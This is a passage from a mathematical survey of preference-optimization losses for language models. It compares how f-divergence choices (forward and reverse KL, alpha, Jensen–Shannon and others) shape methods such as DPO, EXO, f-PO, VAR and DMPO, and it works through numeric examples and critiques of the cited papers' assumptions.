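The exact value has log Z_r in place of the first term. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimate is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. In the three-response example the shortfall is about 0.37/K for large K, so getting within 1% of the true 0.327 takes more than 100 responses per prompt.

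Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, analyze the same kind of error in a different objective, where the reward is the logarithm of how often an answer appears among K attempts. They approximate the bias as −(1−s)/(2Ks) for an answer with true frequency s. With 16 attempts, the average reward is about 0.03 too low for an answer that the model gives half the time, and 0.125 too low for one that it gives a fifth of the time. The bias is largest for rare answers, which discourages exploration. Mohri and colleagues state that no exactly unbiased solution exists for KL in their setting, and construct an estimator whose bias shrinks as 1/K². Their formula does not apply directly to EXO or *f-PO*, where the rewards are given and the samples serve to estimate normalizing constants, but rare responses cause difficulty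 there too. In the running example, C has more than half of the target's probability, but 64% of pairs drawn from π_ref do not contain it.

### The loss for a pair with soft labels

Set K = 2 and call the responses y₁ and y₂. The share v₁ is

exp(g₁)/[exp(g₁) + exp(g₂)] = σ(g₁ − g₂) = q

the model win probability of y₁. In the same way, w₁ = σ(r₁ − r₂) = p, the true win probability under the Bradley–Terry model. The sum has two terms:

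L = p · f(q/p) + (1−p) · f((1−q)/(1−p))

The loss for one pair is thus an f-divergence between two coin flips, one with the model's odds and one with the true odds. A soft label gives p itself instead of just naming a winner. It can come from a reward model or, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes, from the share of votes among several raters. Vote shares are a coarse measure of p. If the true p is 0.731, three independent raters will all agree about 41% of the time, giving a label of exactly 0 or 1.

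The next table shows this calculation for the untrained model, where q = 0.5 for every pair. The "chance" column gives the probability of drawing each pair, in either order, when both responses are sampled independently from π_ref. For example, A and B appear together with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30.

| Pair | Chance | p for the better response | Reverse KL term | Forward KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
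| A and B | 0.30 | 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.434 | 0.328 |
| B and C | 0.12 | 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Same response twice | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over pairs | | | 0.137 | 0.112 |
| True divergence | | | 0.327 | 0.323 |

The pair estimate is 42% of the true reverse KL and 35% of the true forward KL. Repeated responses account for part of the gap. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so a fairer comparison might leave out pairs of identical responses. The estimates then rise to 0.221 for the reverse KL and 0.181 for the forward KL, still well below the true values. With four responses per prompt, repeats included, they are 0.228 and 0.211.

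A biased loss can still have the correct minimizer. With correct soft labels, the loss for every pair is zero when the policy is π*, because q then equals p. If the generator is strictly convex and the pairs connect all the responses, no other policy achieves this. The bias at finite K therefore does not change the optimum when the policy can represent π*. It does affect which policy is best when none can match every p, and how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum. The choice of divergence matters only in these two cases, so a theorem about K → ∞ is weak support for choosing a divergence to use with pairs.

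At the start of training, the expected gradient of the K-response loss for reverse KL is exactly (K−1)/K times the true gradient for any network, so with pairs (K = 2) it has the right direction but half the size. Later in training, the directions can differ. Suppose the policy has reached (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and each response has its own adjustable score. A step along the true gradient of reverse KL lowers the probability of B, which is slightly above its target of 0.292, but a step on the pair loss raises it. For forward KL, the directions already differ at the start. A step along the true gradient leaves B's score almost unchanged, whereas a step on the pair loss raises it because B wins more of its comparisons than it loses.

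The available experiments do not isolate the effect of K. Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively and found that EXO's trade-off between reward and KL to the reference model began to level off as K grew. The forward KL version improved from pairs to K = 4, then got worse at K = 8. They attribute the decline to forward KL itself, which is plausible because a larger K brings the loss closer to the true forward KL. The earlier improvement is harder to interpret because the move from pairs to K = 4 also replaced hard labels with reward model scores. A comparison by Chen and colleagues has the same problem. Training with their loss on several scored responses reached 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, while DPO on all six pairs from four responses reached 7.38. The higher score could be due to the larger K, the softer labels or both.

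### Hard labels and smoothing

Most preference datasets record only a winner. Han and colleagues then set p to approximately 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Exact values would break some losses. For reverse KL, the loser's term is (1−q) log[(1−q)/0], which is infinite unless q is exactly 1. Smoothing avoids this by giving the winner 1 − ε and the loser ε:

L = E_{(x, y_w, y_l)}[(1−ε) · f(q/(1−ε)) + ε · f((1−q)/ε)]

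where q = σ(Δ) is the model win probability of the recorded winner. This is the pairwise *f-PO* loss. Different generators turn it into DPO, EXO and other named methods.

Han and colleagues set ε = 0.001 in their experiments on summarization and dialogue. Read as a probability, this would mean that the loser wins one comparison in a thousand, which corresponds to a reward gap of 6.9. The largest gap in the running example is 2. In *f-PO*, ε is a setting that keeps the loss finite. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the same symbol for the chance that a recorded label has flipped, which is a property of the data that one could try to measure.

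With hard labels, the loss no longer estimates the divergence from π*, even roughly. At ε = 0.001, the reverse KL loss for the untrained model is 2.76 for every pair of different responses, whether A and B or A and C, because the label does not record how much better the winner is. That information comes only from how often the better response wins over many comparisons. For generators other than −log u, averaging the loss over hard labels generally gives a different result from computing the loss on the average label, and this moves the optimum.

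### Assumptions behind the pair loss

The derivation requires both responses to be independent draws from π_ref. Ji and colleagues try to approximate this by first fine-tuning the reference model on data from the same domain or on the chosen responses. If the pairs come from another distribution μ, the K-response estimate converges to the f-divergence between distributions proportional to μ · exp(g) and μ · exp(r). With correct soft labels and unlimited capacity, the minimum is still at π*, as long as μ covers all the responses. But the loss measures a different divergence, because it weights mismatches in proportion to how often μ produces the responses involved.

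The assumption that both responses are drawn independently from π_ref fails in some of the main experiments. Han and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, where several language models wrote the responses, for two of their four benchmark configurations. Selection can violate the assumption even when all the responses come from π_ref. Chen and colleagues describe a common practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with a random one of the rest, which makes the two draws dependent.

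The rewards must also be correct, because soft labels from a reward model lead the policy toward the target defined by that model, including its mistakes. Their scale matters as well as their ranking, since doubling every reward gap changes every p. With hard labels, the developer needs no reward model but has only one label per pair. That label is a random outcome with probability p, and the loss treats it as nearly certain.

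D̂_K is a plug-in estimate, which means it replaces the unknown quantities in the divergence formula with sample averages. A variational bound instead introduces a second function, the critic, and adjusts it to make a lower bound on the divergence as tight as possible. The *f-PO* loss has no critic and guarantees no bound. The estimates in the running example are too low, but others can be too high. Suppose the reference model is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the target is (0.04, 0.01, 0.95) and the policy is (0.01, 0.04, 0.95). The policy and target both give the third response probability 0.95, so KL is only 0.042 in either direction. But nearly all pairs from π_ref contain only the first two responses, whose probabilities under the policy and target differ by a factor of four, and the pair estimate is 0.41.

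One can also motivate the pair loss without any divergence between policies. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from a distance between the policy's implied margin Δ and the reward gap given by the labels, and recovers DPO and several related methods by varying the distance and the source of the rewards. The *f-PO* loss with soft labels has this form. When Δ is close to the true gap, the loss is approximately ½ f″(1) · p(1−p) · (Δ − gap)², which is the pairwise version of the quadratic that all smooth f-divergences share near the target.

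### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

VAR, short for variational alignment with re-weighting, estimates forward KL without comparing responses to the same prompt. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, start from the fact that KL(π*‖π_θ) equals a constant minus the average of log π_θ under the target. Importance sampling again moves the average to the reference model, and minimizing forward KL becomes

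maximize E_{y∼π_ref}[(exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)) · log π_θ(y|x)]

This is supervised fine-tuning with each response weighted in proportion to exp(r/β). At β = 1 in the running example, the weights are 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C. Despite its name, the method uses no critic and no variational bound of the kind described above.

Unlike the K-response estimate, the formula does not need Z_g, because the policy enters as log π_θ, which is already normalized. If Z(x) were known, the gradient would be unbiased even with a single response per prompt. Every weight is positive, so training never directly lowers a response's probability. Du and colleagues think this helps keep training stable, because a loss with negative weights can fall without limit as the probability of a disliked response approaches zero.

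The weak point is their estimate of Z(x). For prompt x_i in a batch of B prompts, each with one response, they use

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β) · π_ref(y_j|x_i)

Most of the y_j are answers to other prompts, which the reward model scores as if they were answers to x_i. If the responses were drawn from π_ref, the factor π_ref would be wrong, because a plain average of exp(r/β) would already estimate Z. Du and colleagues justify the factor by assuming that the responses in a batch are spread uniformly over all possible texts. The estimate would then be correct up to a constant factor, but answers to a few prompts are far from a uniform sample of all texts.

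A response written for one prompt is usually an extremely improbable answer to another. The prompt's own response then dominates the sum, so Ẑ(x_i) is close to exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β) · π_ref(y_i|x_i)/B. Dividing by this estimate cancels the reward and leaves a weight of B/π_ref(y_i|x_i), which is enormous for an answer of ordinary length. A working implementation would presumably have to rescale these probabilities in a way the published formula does not show.

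Du and colleagues defend the estimate with experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. The average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning was 67.49 with B = 2, 68.28 with B = 4 and 68.42 with B = 8. When they instead drew eight responses from π_ref for each prompt, which takes more computation, the average was 68.32. They also show that the variance of Ẑ falls as B grows, but low variance does not rule out a large bias. The benchmark results could also mean that the accuracy of Ẑ matters little. An error in Z(x) changes how much a prompt counts relative to others, but not the relative weights of different responses to that prompt, provided they share the same estimate.

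VAR did better than DPO in most comparisons. On dialogues testing helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama 3.1 8B reached an average reward of 62.06 with VAR and 59.48 with DPO when training began from the base model. When training began from a supervised fine-tuned model, the scores were 68.32 and 68.04. The same reward model supplied VAR's training weights and graded the results, which favors VAR, but VAR also did better in most cases when GPT-4o was the judge. Since DPO also corresponds to forward KL, the direction of the divergence cannot explain the difference. VAR trained on reward scores, while DPO used only the winner and loser of each pair, and this alone might account for VAR's lead.

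## Which divergence gives which training loss

With hard labels and smoothing, the *f-PO* loss for one pair is

L = (1−ε) · f(q/(1−ε)) + ε · f((1−q)/ε)

where q = σ(Δ) is the model win probability of the recorded winner. Choosing the generator f turns this into DPO, EXO or another method. Since q changes at the rate q(1−q) as the margin Δ grows, the downward slope of the loss is

W = −dL/dΔ = q(1−q) · [f′((1−q)/ε) − f′(q/(1−ε))]

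A gradient step on the pair changes the network's parameters in proportion to W · β · ∇[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)], where W is the pair's weight. Only W depends on f, so for hard-labeled pairs the choice of divergence determines only how much weight each pair gets at each value of q.

When training starts from the reference model, every pair has q = 0.5 and so the same weight. The first full gradient therefore has the same direction for every generator and differs only in size. The directions start to differ later, as some margins grow and others shrink.

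### Forward KL gives DPO

For the forward KL generator, f(u) = −log u, the loss is

L = −(1−ε) log q − ε log(1−q) + constant

At ε = 0 this is −log σ(Δ), the DPO loss. With a positive ε it is DPO with label smoothing. The weight is 1 − ε − q, so it falls linearly as q rises. Without smoothing, the weight is always positive because q never reaches 1, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. With smoothing, the weight is zero at q = 1 − ε and negative above it, so training reduces Δ for any pair whose q is above 1 − ε.

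### Reverse KL gives EXO

For f(u) = u log u, the loss is the one Ji and colleagues use for EXO on preference pairs:

L = q log[q/(1−ε)] + (1−q) log[(1−q)/ε]

Let m = log((1−ε)/ε), which is 6.91 at ε = 0.001. The loss then becomes

L = m(1−q) − H(q) + constant

where H(q) = −q log q − (1−q) log(1−q) is the entropy of a coin with odds q. This is the RLHF objective for a world with two responses. Picking the winner earns a reward of m, picking the loser earns nothing, and the entropy term favors keeping the choice uncertain. The weight is

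W = q(1−q)(m − Δ)

The factor m − Δ is largest for badly ranked pairs, but as q approaches 0, q(1−q) shrinks much faster than m − Δ grows, so their product approaches 0.

EXO needs a positive ε, but the exact value has a limited effect because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Cutting ε from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles m to 13.8. As ε shrinks further, the entropy term matters less and the loss becomes nearly proportional to 1 − q, the model's probability of picking the loser.

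### Alpha-divergences lie between them

The alpha generator gives

L = [1 − (1−ε)^α · q^(1−α) − ε^α · (1−q)^(1−α)] / [α(1−α)]

W = q(1−q) · [((1−ε)/q)^α − (ε/(1−q))^α] / α

At a fixed positive ε, these become the EXO loss and weight as α → 0 and those of smoothed DPO as α → 1. With ε = 0 and α between 0 and 1, they simplify to

L = (1 − q^(1−α)) / [α(1−α)]

W = q^(1−α) · (1−q) / α

Apart from the constant factor 1/α, the unsmoothed loss is the loss *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) proposed for classifiers, with exponent 1 − α. It ranges from ordinary cross-entropy, which corresponds to DPO, to the mean absolute error, 1 − q. Results on training classifiers with wrong labels therefore apply fairly directly to preference optimization.

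The simplified formulas are poor approximations when α is small. Han and colleagues used α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 in their experiments on summarization and dialogue. With these values, ε^α is 0.50, so the second term is too large to ignore. At q = 0.5, the true weight is 1.34, half the 2.68 that the ε = 0 formula gives.

The direction of the α scale differs between papers. *APO* (Wang, 2025) applies alpha-divergences to groups of responses sampled during training and uses the same α scale as *f-PO*. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* reverses the scale for its method, α-DPG.

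| Method | α for reverse KL | α for forward KL | Equivalent α in *f-PO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f-PO* | 0 | 1 | α |
| APO | 0 | 1 | α |
| α-DPG | 1 | 0 | 1 − α |

Setting α = 0.9 therefore gives a divergence close to DPO's in *f-PO* and APO, but close to EXO's in α-DPG. All three give the same divergence at α = ½.

### Jensen–Shannon, Jeffrey and squared Hellinger

Squared Hellinger gives the loss

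L = 2 − 2√((1−ε)q) − 2√(ε(1−q))

This loss is half the alpha loss at α = ½. Its weight without smoothing is √q · (1−q).

The Jeffrey divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL, and its loss factors neatly:

L = (1−ε−q)(m−Δ)

The weight in a Jeffrey loss is the sum of the DPO and EXO weights, (1−ε−q) + q(1−q)(m−Δ). The DPO part stays close to 1 as q approaches 0, so a badly ranked pair always keeps a substantial weight.

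Jensen–Shannon, with the factor of ½ in its generator, gives a longer expression that at ε = 0 reduces to

L = log 2 + ½[q log q − (1+q) log(1+q)]

W = ½ q(1−q) log((1+q)/q)

The unsmoothed Jensen–Shannon loss for a pair can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however wrongly the model ranks it. The limit for EXO at ε = 0.001 is 6.91. The DPO and Jeffrey losses have no limit because both contain forward KL, which grows indefinitely as q approaches 0.

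### How much each pair counts

The next table compares the weights at ε = 0.001. The second column gives the weight of a pair at the start of training, when q = 0.5, and the columns after it give weights as multiples of that starting weight.

| Loss | Weight at q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | 0.499 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Jeffrey | 2.226 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
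| Squared Hellinger | 0.342 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.137 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| Alpha, α = 0.1 | 1.336 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | 1.727 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.013 |

The starting weights differ by a factor of 16, but this matters little in practice because Han and colleagues used the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor.

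The six losses are similar on pairs the model ranks correctly. At q = 0.9, every weight is between a fifth and just over a quarter of its starting value. The losses differ much more on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Compared with a pair at q = 0.9 under the same loss, a pair at q = 0.01 gets ten times that weight under DPO and about a quarter of that weight under EXO. Alpha at 0.1 is close to EXO throughout.

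A loss is convex in Δ wherever its weight falls as Δ grows. The DPO weight always falls, with or without smoothing, so the DPO loss is convex everywhere. The EXO weight at ε = 0.001 rises until q reaches about 0.43 and then falls, so the EXO loss is not convex below that point. The weight of the unsmoothed alpha loss peaks at q = (1−α)/(2−α), which is ⅓ at α = ½.

Although the loss is not convex, it has no false optimum for a single pair. W is positive for every q below 1 − ε, so each step moves the margin toward the optimum, though the steps are tiny where the loss is nearly flat. But pairs share the network's parameters, so the gradients from other pairs can easily outweigh the small gradient from a badly ranked one. The network may then converge with that pair still ranked wrongly.

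### Mislabeled pairs and hard pairs

Whether this is desirable depends on why the model disagrees with the label. If the labeler clicked the wrong button, the pair should be ignored. If the label is right and the distinction is subtle, the pair may be among the most useful in the dataset.

Research on noisy labels describes the same tradeoff. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss* notes that cross-entropy emphasizes examples whose labels the model gives low probability, which helps when the data are clean but leads to overfitting when labels are wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) makes the same point and places Jensen–Shannon between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, which matches its position in the table. Some papers describe the mean absolute error as treating all examples equally, because its slope in q is the same for every example. But its weight with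 respect to the margin is q(1−q), so it nearly ignores examples that the model gets badly wrong.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO is not robust to flipped preference labels. It proposes Hölder-DPO, which replaces KL with a divergence chosen so that the influence of an extreme mislabeled pair falls to zero. The paper describes Hölder-DPO as the first algorithm proven to have this property. The weights of EXO, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha losses with α below 1 also go to zero as q does. This suggests that these losses are at least partly protected too, although a proof would require more than a vanishing weight.

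*FocalPO* (2025) gets a similarly shaped weight without using a divergence, by multiplying the DPO loss by a factor that depends on q. The weight is bell-shaped, highest for margins near zero and low for pairs the model ranks clearly right or badly wrong. The stated aim is to shift training toward pairs the model already ranks correctly. EXO's loss has a similar bell-shaped weight built in. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a loss that also aims for robustness, but does so by keeping large gradients on examples that are already correct, so that they can outweigh the corrupted ones.

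The drawback is underfitting. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* that existing versions of the generalized cross-entropy are nonconvex in the margins and so perform poorly on complex datasets. They propose a convex reformulation. Similarly, EXO may fail to fit difficult comparisons along with the mislabeled ones.

A surprising label in preference data need not be a mistake, a complication that mostly does not arise in the classification papers. In the three-response example, A beats C in 12% of honest comparisons. A policy at π* gives such a record q = 0.119. Compared with a pair at q = 0.5, EXO gives this record about half the weight, while DPO gives it nearly twice the weight. These records are evidence that C beats A with probability 0.881 rather than 1, so discounting them can distort the odds the model learns.

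### One optimum, different paths

Most preference datasets contain each pair of responses only once. If the model is flexible enough to fit every pair separately, all strictly convex generators lead to the same place. Setting W to zero gives f′(q/(1−ε)) = f′((1−q)/ε). For a strictly convex f, the slope f′ never takes the same value twice, so the two arguments must be equal, and

q = 1 − ε, or Δ = m

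At ε = 0.001 and β = 0.5, the value Han and colleagues used as the exponent on the policy in their preference experiments, reaching this optimum would multiply the odds of the winner against the loser by 999², or about a million. This factor is the same whether the true reward gap is 0.1 or 10. Without smoothing, losses that remain finite, such as DPO's, have no finite optimum, and the margin grows as long as training continues.

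The generator therefore affects only the path of training. Suppose each pair has its own margin, which moves at a speed equal to the pair's weight. Under DPO, a pair takes about half as long to climb from q = 0.01 to 0.5 as from 0.5 to 0.9. Under EXO with ε = 0.001, the first climb takes more than four times as long as the second. If training stops early, the EXO model will have widened the margins on easy pairs and left many of its ranking errors in place, while more of the DPO model's training will have gone toward correcting such errors.

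Han and colleagues trained for one pass over the data at a small learning rate, so the path training takes matters in practice. The shared optimum also requires a model that can fit each pair separately. A real network has to treat similar pairs similarly, so when their labels conflict it must compromise, and the compromise depends on f even after unlimited training. The result also depends on f when labelers compare the same two responses repeatedly and disagree.

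If the generator shapes the path, one can also change it along the way. Wang does this in APO, beginning near forward KL at α = 0.9 and moving toward 0.35. The rule is

α = 0.9 − 0.55 · c · p

where c measures how concentrated the policy is on a few of the sampled responses and p measures how much the average reward has recently improved. Because the formula multiplies them, a policy that is confident without improving goes back toward forward KL. Wang's reasoning is that forward KL helps the policy find good responses, while reverse KL concentrates it on what it has found. In these experiments, on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, values below about 0.3 consistently made the policy collapse onto a few responses without clear gains in reward. Those responses came from the policy itself, with new groups at every step, so the result need not carry over to a fixed dataset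 of pairs.

### The SimPO-style variant

For their larger models, Han and colleagues replaced the margin inside the loss with one borrowed from SimPO, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024:

Δ̂ = (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a constant. This margin saves computation because training no longer runs the reference model. It also compares average log-probabilities per token, so a response does not score lower just because it is long.

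Han and colleagues present γ as an approximation to β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], the part of the original margin that contains the reference model. That quantity varies across pairs and is negative whenever the reference model favors y_l, so a single positive constant can't approximate it well. In effect, π_ref is only the starting point of training, and the loss no longer targets π*.

With γ = 0 and perfect soft labels, one can work out what the target becomes. Matching every win probability requires the average log-probability per token to equal (r + c)/β for some constant c, which gives

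π(y|x) = exp(|y| · (r(x,y) + c)/β)

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If A, B and C in the running example are each one token long and β = 1, this policy is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), the same as the ideal model π° above, and no longer reflects the reference model's preference for A. If A is two tokens long instead, the policy changes to (0.010, 0.266, 0.724), even though no reward has changed.

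A positive γ takes the loss further from the theory. One of the Mistral models uses γ = 1.6, which gives q = 0.17 for two responses with equal average log-probabilities, whichever one won. If q were a win probability, the two values would add up to 1, but they add up to 0.34. γ acts as a gap that the winner must exceed before q passes one half.

The *f-PO* theorems therefore do not cover these runs. The choice of divergence also has little effect on them, because Han and colleagues set α to 0.99 for three of the four models and 0.925 for the fourth. At α = 0.99 without smoothing, the weight of a pair differs from SimPO's weight, 1 − q, by less than 5% for any q above 0.01. A benchmark gain over SimPO at that setting is weak evidence that the choice of divergence helped.

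### Reverse KL for diffusion models

In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduce DMPO, which adapts the EXO loss to diffusion models. These models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in T steps. Li and colleagues also show that Diffusion-DPO, an earlier adaptation of DPO to these models, corresponds to forward KL.

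The margin is hard to compute for diffusion models. A language model can compute the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but a diffusion model would have to sum over every sequence of noisy intermediate images that could lead to the same image, which is infeasible. DMPO therefore works with the probability of a whole sequence, from noise to image, and defines the margin as an average over sequences that end in the two images of a pair. This margin still takes too much computation to use directly in the reverse KL loss, so DMPO estimates the loss from one randomly chosen step at a time.

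In practice, each update works as follows. The algorithm picks a step t and adds the corresponding amount of noise to the preferred and the rejected image. The trained model and the frozen reference model each predict the noise in both. Let e_θ and e_ref be their squared errors. The margin for that step is

Δ_t = −β · [(e_θ(y_w) − e_ref(y_w)) − (e_θ(y_l) − e_ref(y_l))]

where β absorbs the number of steps and a factor that depends on the noise level. The margin is positive when training has improved the predictions for the preferred image more than those for the rejected one. DMPO then computes q = σ(Δ_t) and applies the EXO loss unchanged. (Li and colleagues write α for the smoothing ε.) The method costs the same as Diffusion-DPO.

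Moving from the average margin to single steps relies on Jensen's inequality, which needs a convex loss. The DPO loss is convex everywhere, so the single-step loss is always an upper bound on the loss for the whole sequence. The EXO loss is convex only on an interval. Li and colleagues prove that this interval contains both Δ = 0, where training starts, and the optimum Δ = m, and they assume it is wide enough in practice.

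At ε = 0.01, the DMPO paper's setting for two of its three models, the interval runs from about −0.41 to 5.60. The inequality requires the margins at the individual steps to stay inside this interval, which the paper's argument about the path from 0 to m doesn't establish. The inequality can fail for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If the margins at two steps are −6 and −2, the average of the two losses is 4.13, but the loss at the average margin of −4 is 4.43, so the supposed upper bound is too low. DMPO can still work well as a training loss in such cases, but it no longer bounds the quantity it was derived from.

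Li and colleagues also prove that DMPO follows the same gradient as RLHF, but the proof assumes many samples per prompt and β = 1. Training uses pairs with hard labels, so the theorem only loosely supports it.

An experiment with points in a plane illustrates the difference between the methods. The preferred points came from two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4, and the rejected points came from a third. After training with Diffusion-DPO, the model spread its samples fairly evenly outside the rejected region. After training with DMPO, it concentrated them on the larger preferred cluster. This is the behavior expected from reverse KL, but it does not show which model came closer to its target. The target policy π* depends on the reference model and the rejected points as well as the preferred ones, so it is not simply the distribution of the preferred points.

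## Variational bounds on divergences estimated from preferences

The *f-PO* losses are plug-in estimates, so computing them requires formulas for both distributions. A variational bound requires only samples from each and a critic, which is a function that scores responses. Several preference losses, including DPO, are variational bounds whose critic is defined by the policy itself.

### A lower bound with a critic

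The convex conjugate of a generator f is

f*(t) = max over u of [ut − f(u)]

By this definition, f(u) ≥ ut − f*(t) for every t, which means that each t gives a straight line lying on or below the curve of f. Now let u be P/Q at some response, let t be the critic's score T for that response, and average both sides under Q. Averaging (P/Q)·T under Q is the same as averaging T under P, so

D_f(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)]

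The line touches the curve when t = f′(u). The best critic is therefore T = f′(P/Q), and it turns the inequality into an equality:

D_f(P‖Q) = sup over T of { E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] }

This is the variational representation of the f-divergence. The right-hand side contains only averages of a known function, so samples from P and Q are enough to estimate it. In 2010, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan published a method that uses the formula to estimate divergences and density ratios. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka applied it to generative modeling in 2016 with f-GAN. This method trains a critic network to raise the bound, which estimates how far generated samples are from real data, and a generator network to lower that estimate.

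"Variational" has a different meaning in variational inference, where one varies an approximating distribution to bring it close to a fixed target. RLHF is variational in this sense because its objective is a lower bound on β log Z, and tightening that bound moves the policy toward π*. Tightening a critic's bound instead improves the estimate of the divergence between P and Q, which both stay fixed.

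### Chosen against rejected responses

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, apply the representation to preference data. P is the distribution of chosen responses and Q the distribution of rejected ones. The critic is ψ(g), where g(y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] and ψ is an increasing link function that keeps the critic in the range where f* is finite. Training minimizes the negative of the bound:

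L = −E_P[ψ(g)] + E_Q[f*(ψ(g))]

The first term raises the probability of chosen responses, and the second lowers the probability of rejected ones. Each response contributes separately, so the data need not come in pairs.

Unlike f-GAN, this setup has a critic but no generator. The dataset fixes P and Q, so changing the policy does not change D_f(P‖Q). Training maximizes an estimate of the separation between good and bad responses, and the policy is a by-product of the best critic. In *f-PO*, by contrast, the policy is one of the two distributions, and training brings it closer to the other.

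To find the policy that results, suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from π_ref, and let w(y) be the chance that y beats a random response from π_ref. Then P(y) = 2π_ref(y)·w(y) and Q(y) = 2π_ref(y)·(1 − w(y)), so

u(y) = P(y)/Q(y) = w(y)/(1 − w(y))

This ratio is the odds of winning against a random response. The next table gives the values for the running example, where a coin flip decides between two copies of the same response.

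| Response | w | Chosen (P) | Rejected (Q) | log u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.645 | −0.599 |
| B | 0.569 | 0.342 | 0.258 | 0.279 |
| C | 0.760 | 0.304 | 0.096 | 1.151 |

KL(P‖Q) is 0.233 here, and the best critic, 1 + log u, gives a bound of exactly this value. A critic that scores every response 1 gives a bound of 0. Halving the log u term in the best critic reduces the bound to 0.170, and doubling it reduces the bound to −0.142, so a critic with too large a log u term can give a looser bound than a constant critic.

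If training sets g to log u plus a constant, the policy is proportional to π_ref·u^(1/β). At β = 1, this policy is (0.211, 0.304, 0.485), while π* is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The gap in g between A and C is 1.75, although their rewards differ by 2. Averaging over opponents shrinks the gap in g, which can never exceed the gap in reward. With rewards this close together, this has nearly the same effect as raising β by 14%. With rewards of 0, 5 and 10, the gap in g between A and C would be 3.26 instead of 10.

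The odds also depend on what each response is compared with. If a different model had generated the pairs, w would change even if the rewards stayed the same. But w is defined whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki also estimate the density ratio of preferred to unpreferred responses, and they see the main advantage as not having to assume a preference model. They argue that if the assumed preference model is wrong, more data won't necessarily bring the policy closer to what people want.

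### The choice of link

Haldar and colleagues match two existing methods to divergences. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from responses that people individually marked as good or bad, corresponds to total variation. BCO (binary classifier optimization), which trains g to classify responses as chosen or rejected, corresponds to Jensen–Shannon. Their own method, KLDO, uses KL(P‖Q). The table lists these and other cases, without constant terms. Its last column gives the difference in the best g between A and C.

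| Divergence | Link ψ(g) | Loss if chosen | Loss if rejected | Best g | A-to-C gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | g | −g | e^(g−1) | 1 + log u | 1.75 |
| KL(Q‖P) | −e^(−g) | e^(−g) | g | log u | 1.75 |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled (BCO) | log 2σ(g) | −log σ(g) | −log σ(−g) | log u | 1.75 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − e^(−g) | e^(−g) | e^g | ½ log u | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared | g | −g | g + g²/4 | 2(u − 1) | 5.2 |
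| Total variation (KTO) | σ(g) − ½ | −σ(g) | σ(g) | ±∞ | no limit |

Most of these links come from *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach to reinforcement learning. For total variation, the paper lists ½σ(g), which covers only half of the allowed range from −½ to ½, so the loss estimates half the total variation. The link in the table covers the whole range and leads to the same policy.

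Changing the divergence here can change which policy is best, as in f-DPO, but much of the change comes from the link. With the link f′(e^g), log u is the best g for every smooth, strictly convex generator, so squared Hellinger and chi-squared could lead to the same policy as Jensen–Shannon. Total variation is different because its best critic takes only two values, which indicate whether a response wins more than half its comparisons but not by how much.

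The entries for the best g assume that the policy can produce any critic, but its probabilities must sum to 1, so it can produce only critics for which exp(g/β) averages 1 under π_ref. In the running example at β = 1, setting g = log u would require probabilities that sum to 1.30. For any β up to 1, the required sum exceeds 1 whenever some responses win more often than others.

Normalizing the probabilities subtracts the same constant from every g, and most of these losses depend on that constant. The policy that minimizes the Jensen–Shannon loss in the table is (0.251, 0.332, 0.417), with a gap of 1.42 between A and C. For total variation, it is (0, 0.35, 0.65). KTO and BCO, as published, subtract a reference point from g, which can partly compensate for the missing constant.

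### KLDO

KLDO avoids the difficulty. Adding a constant c to the critic in the KL bound and choosing the best c gives the Donsker–Varadhan form,

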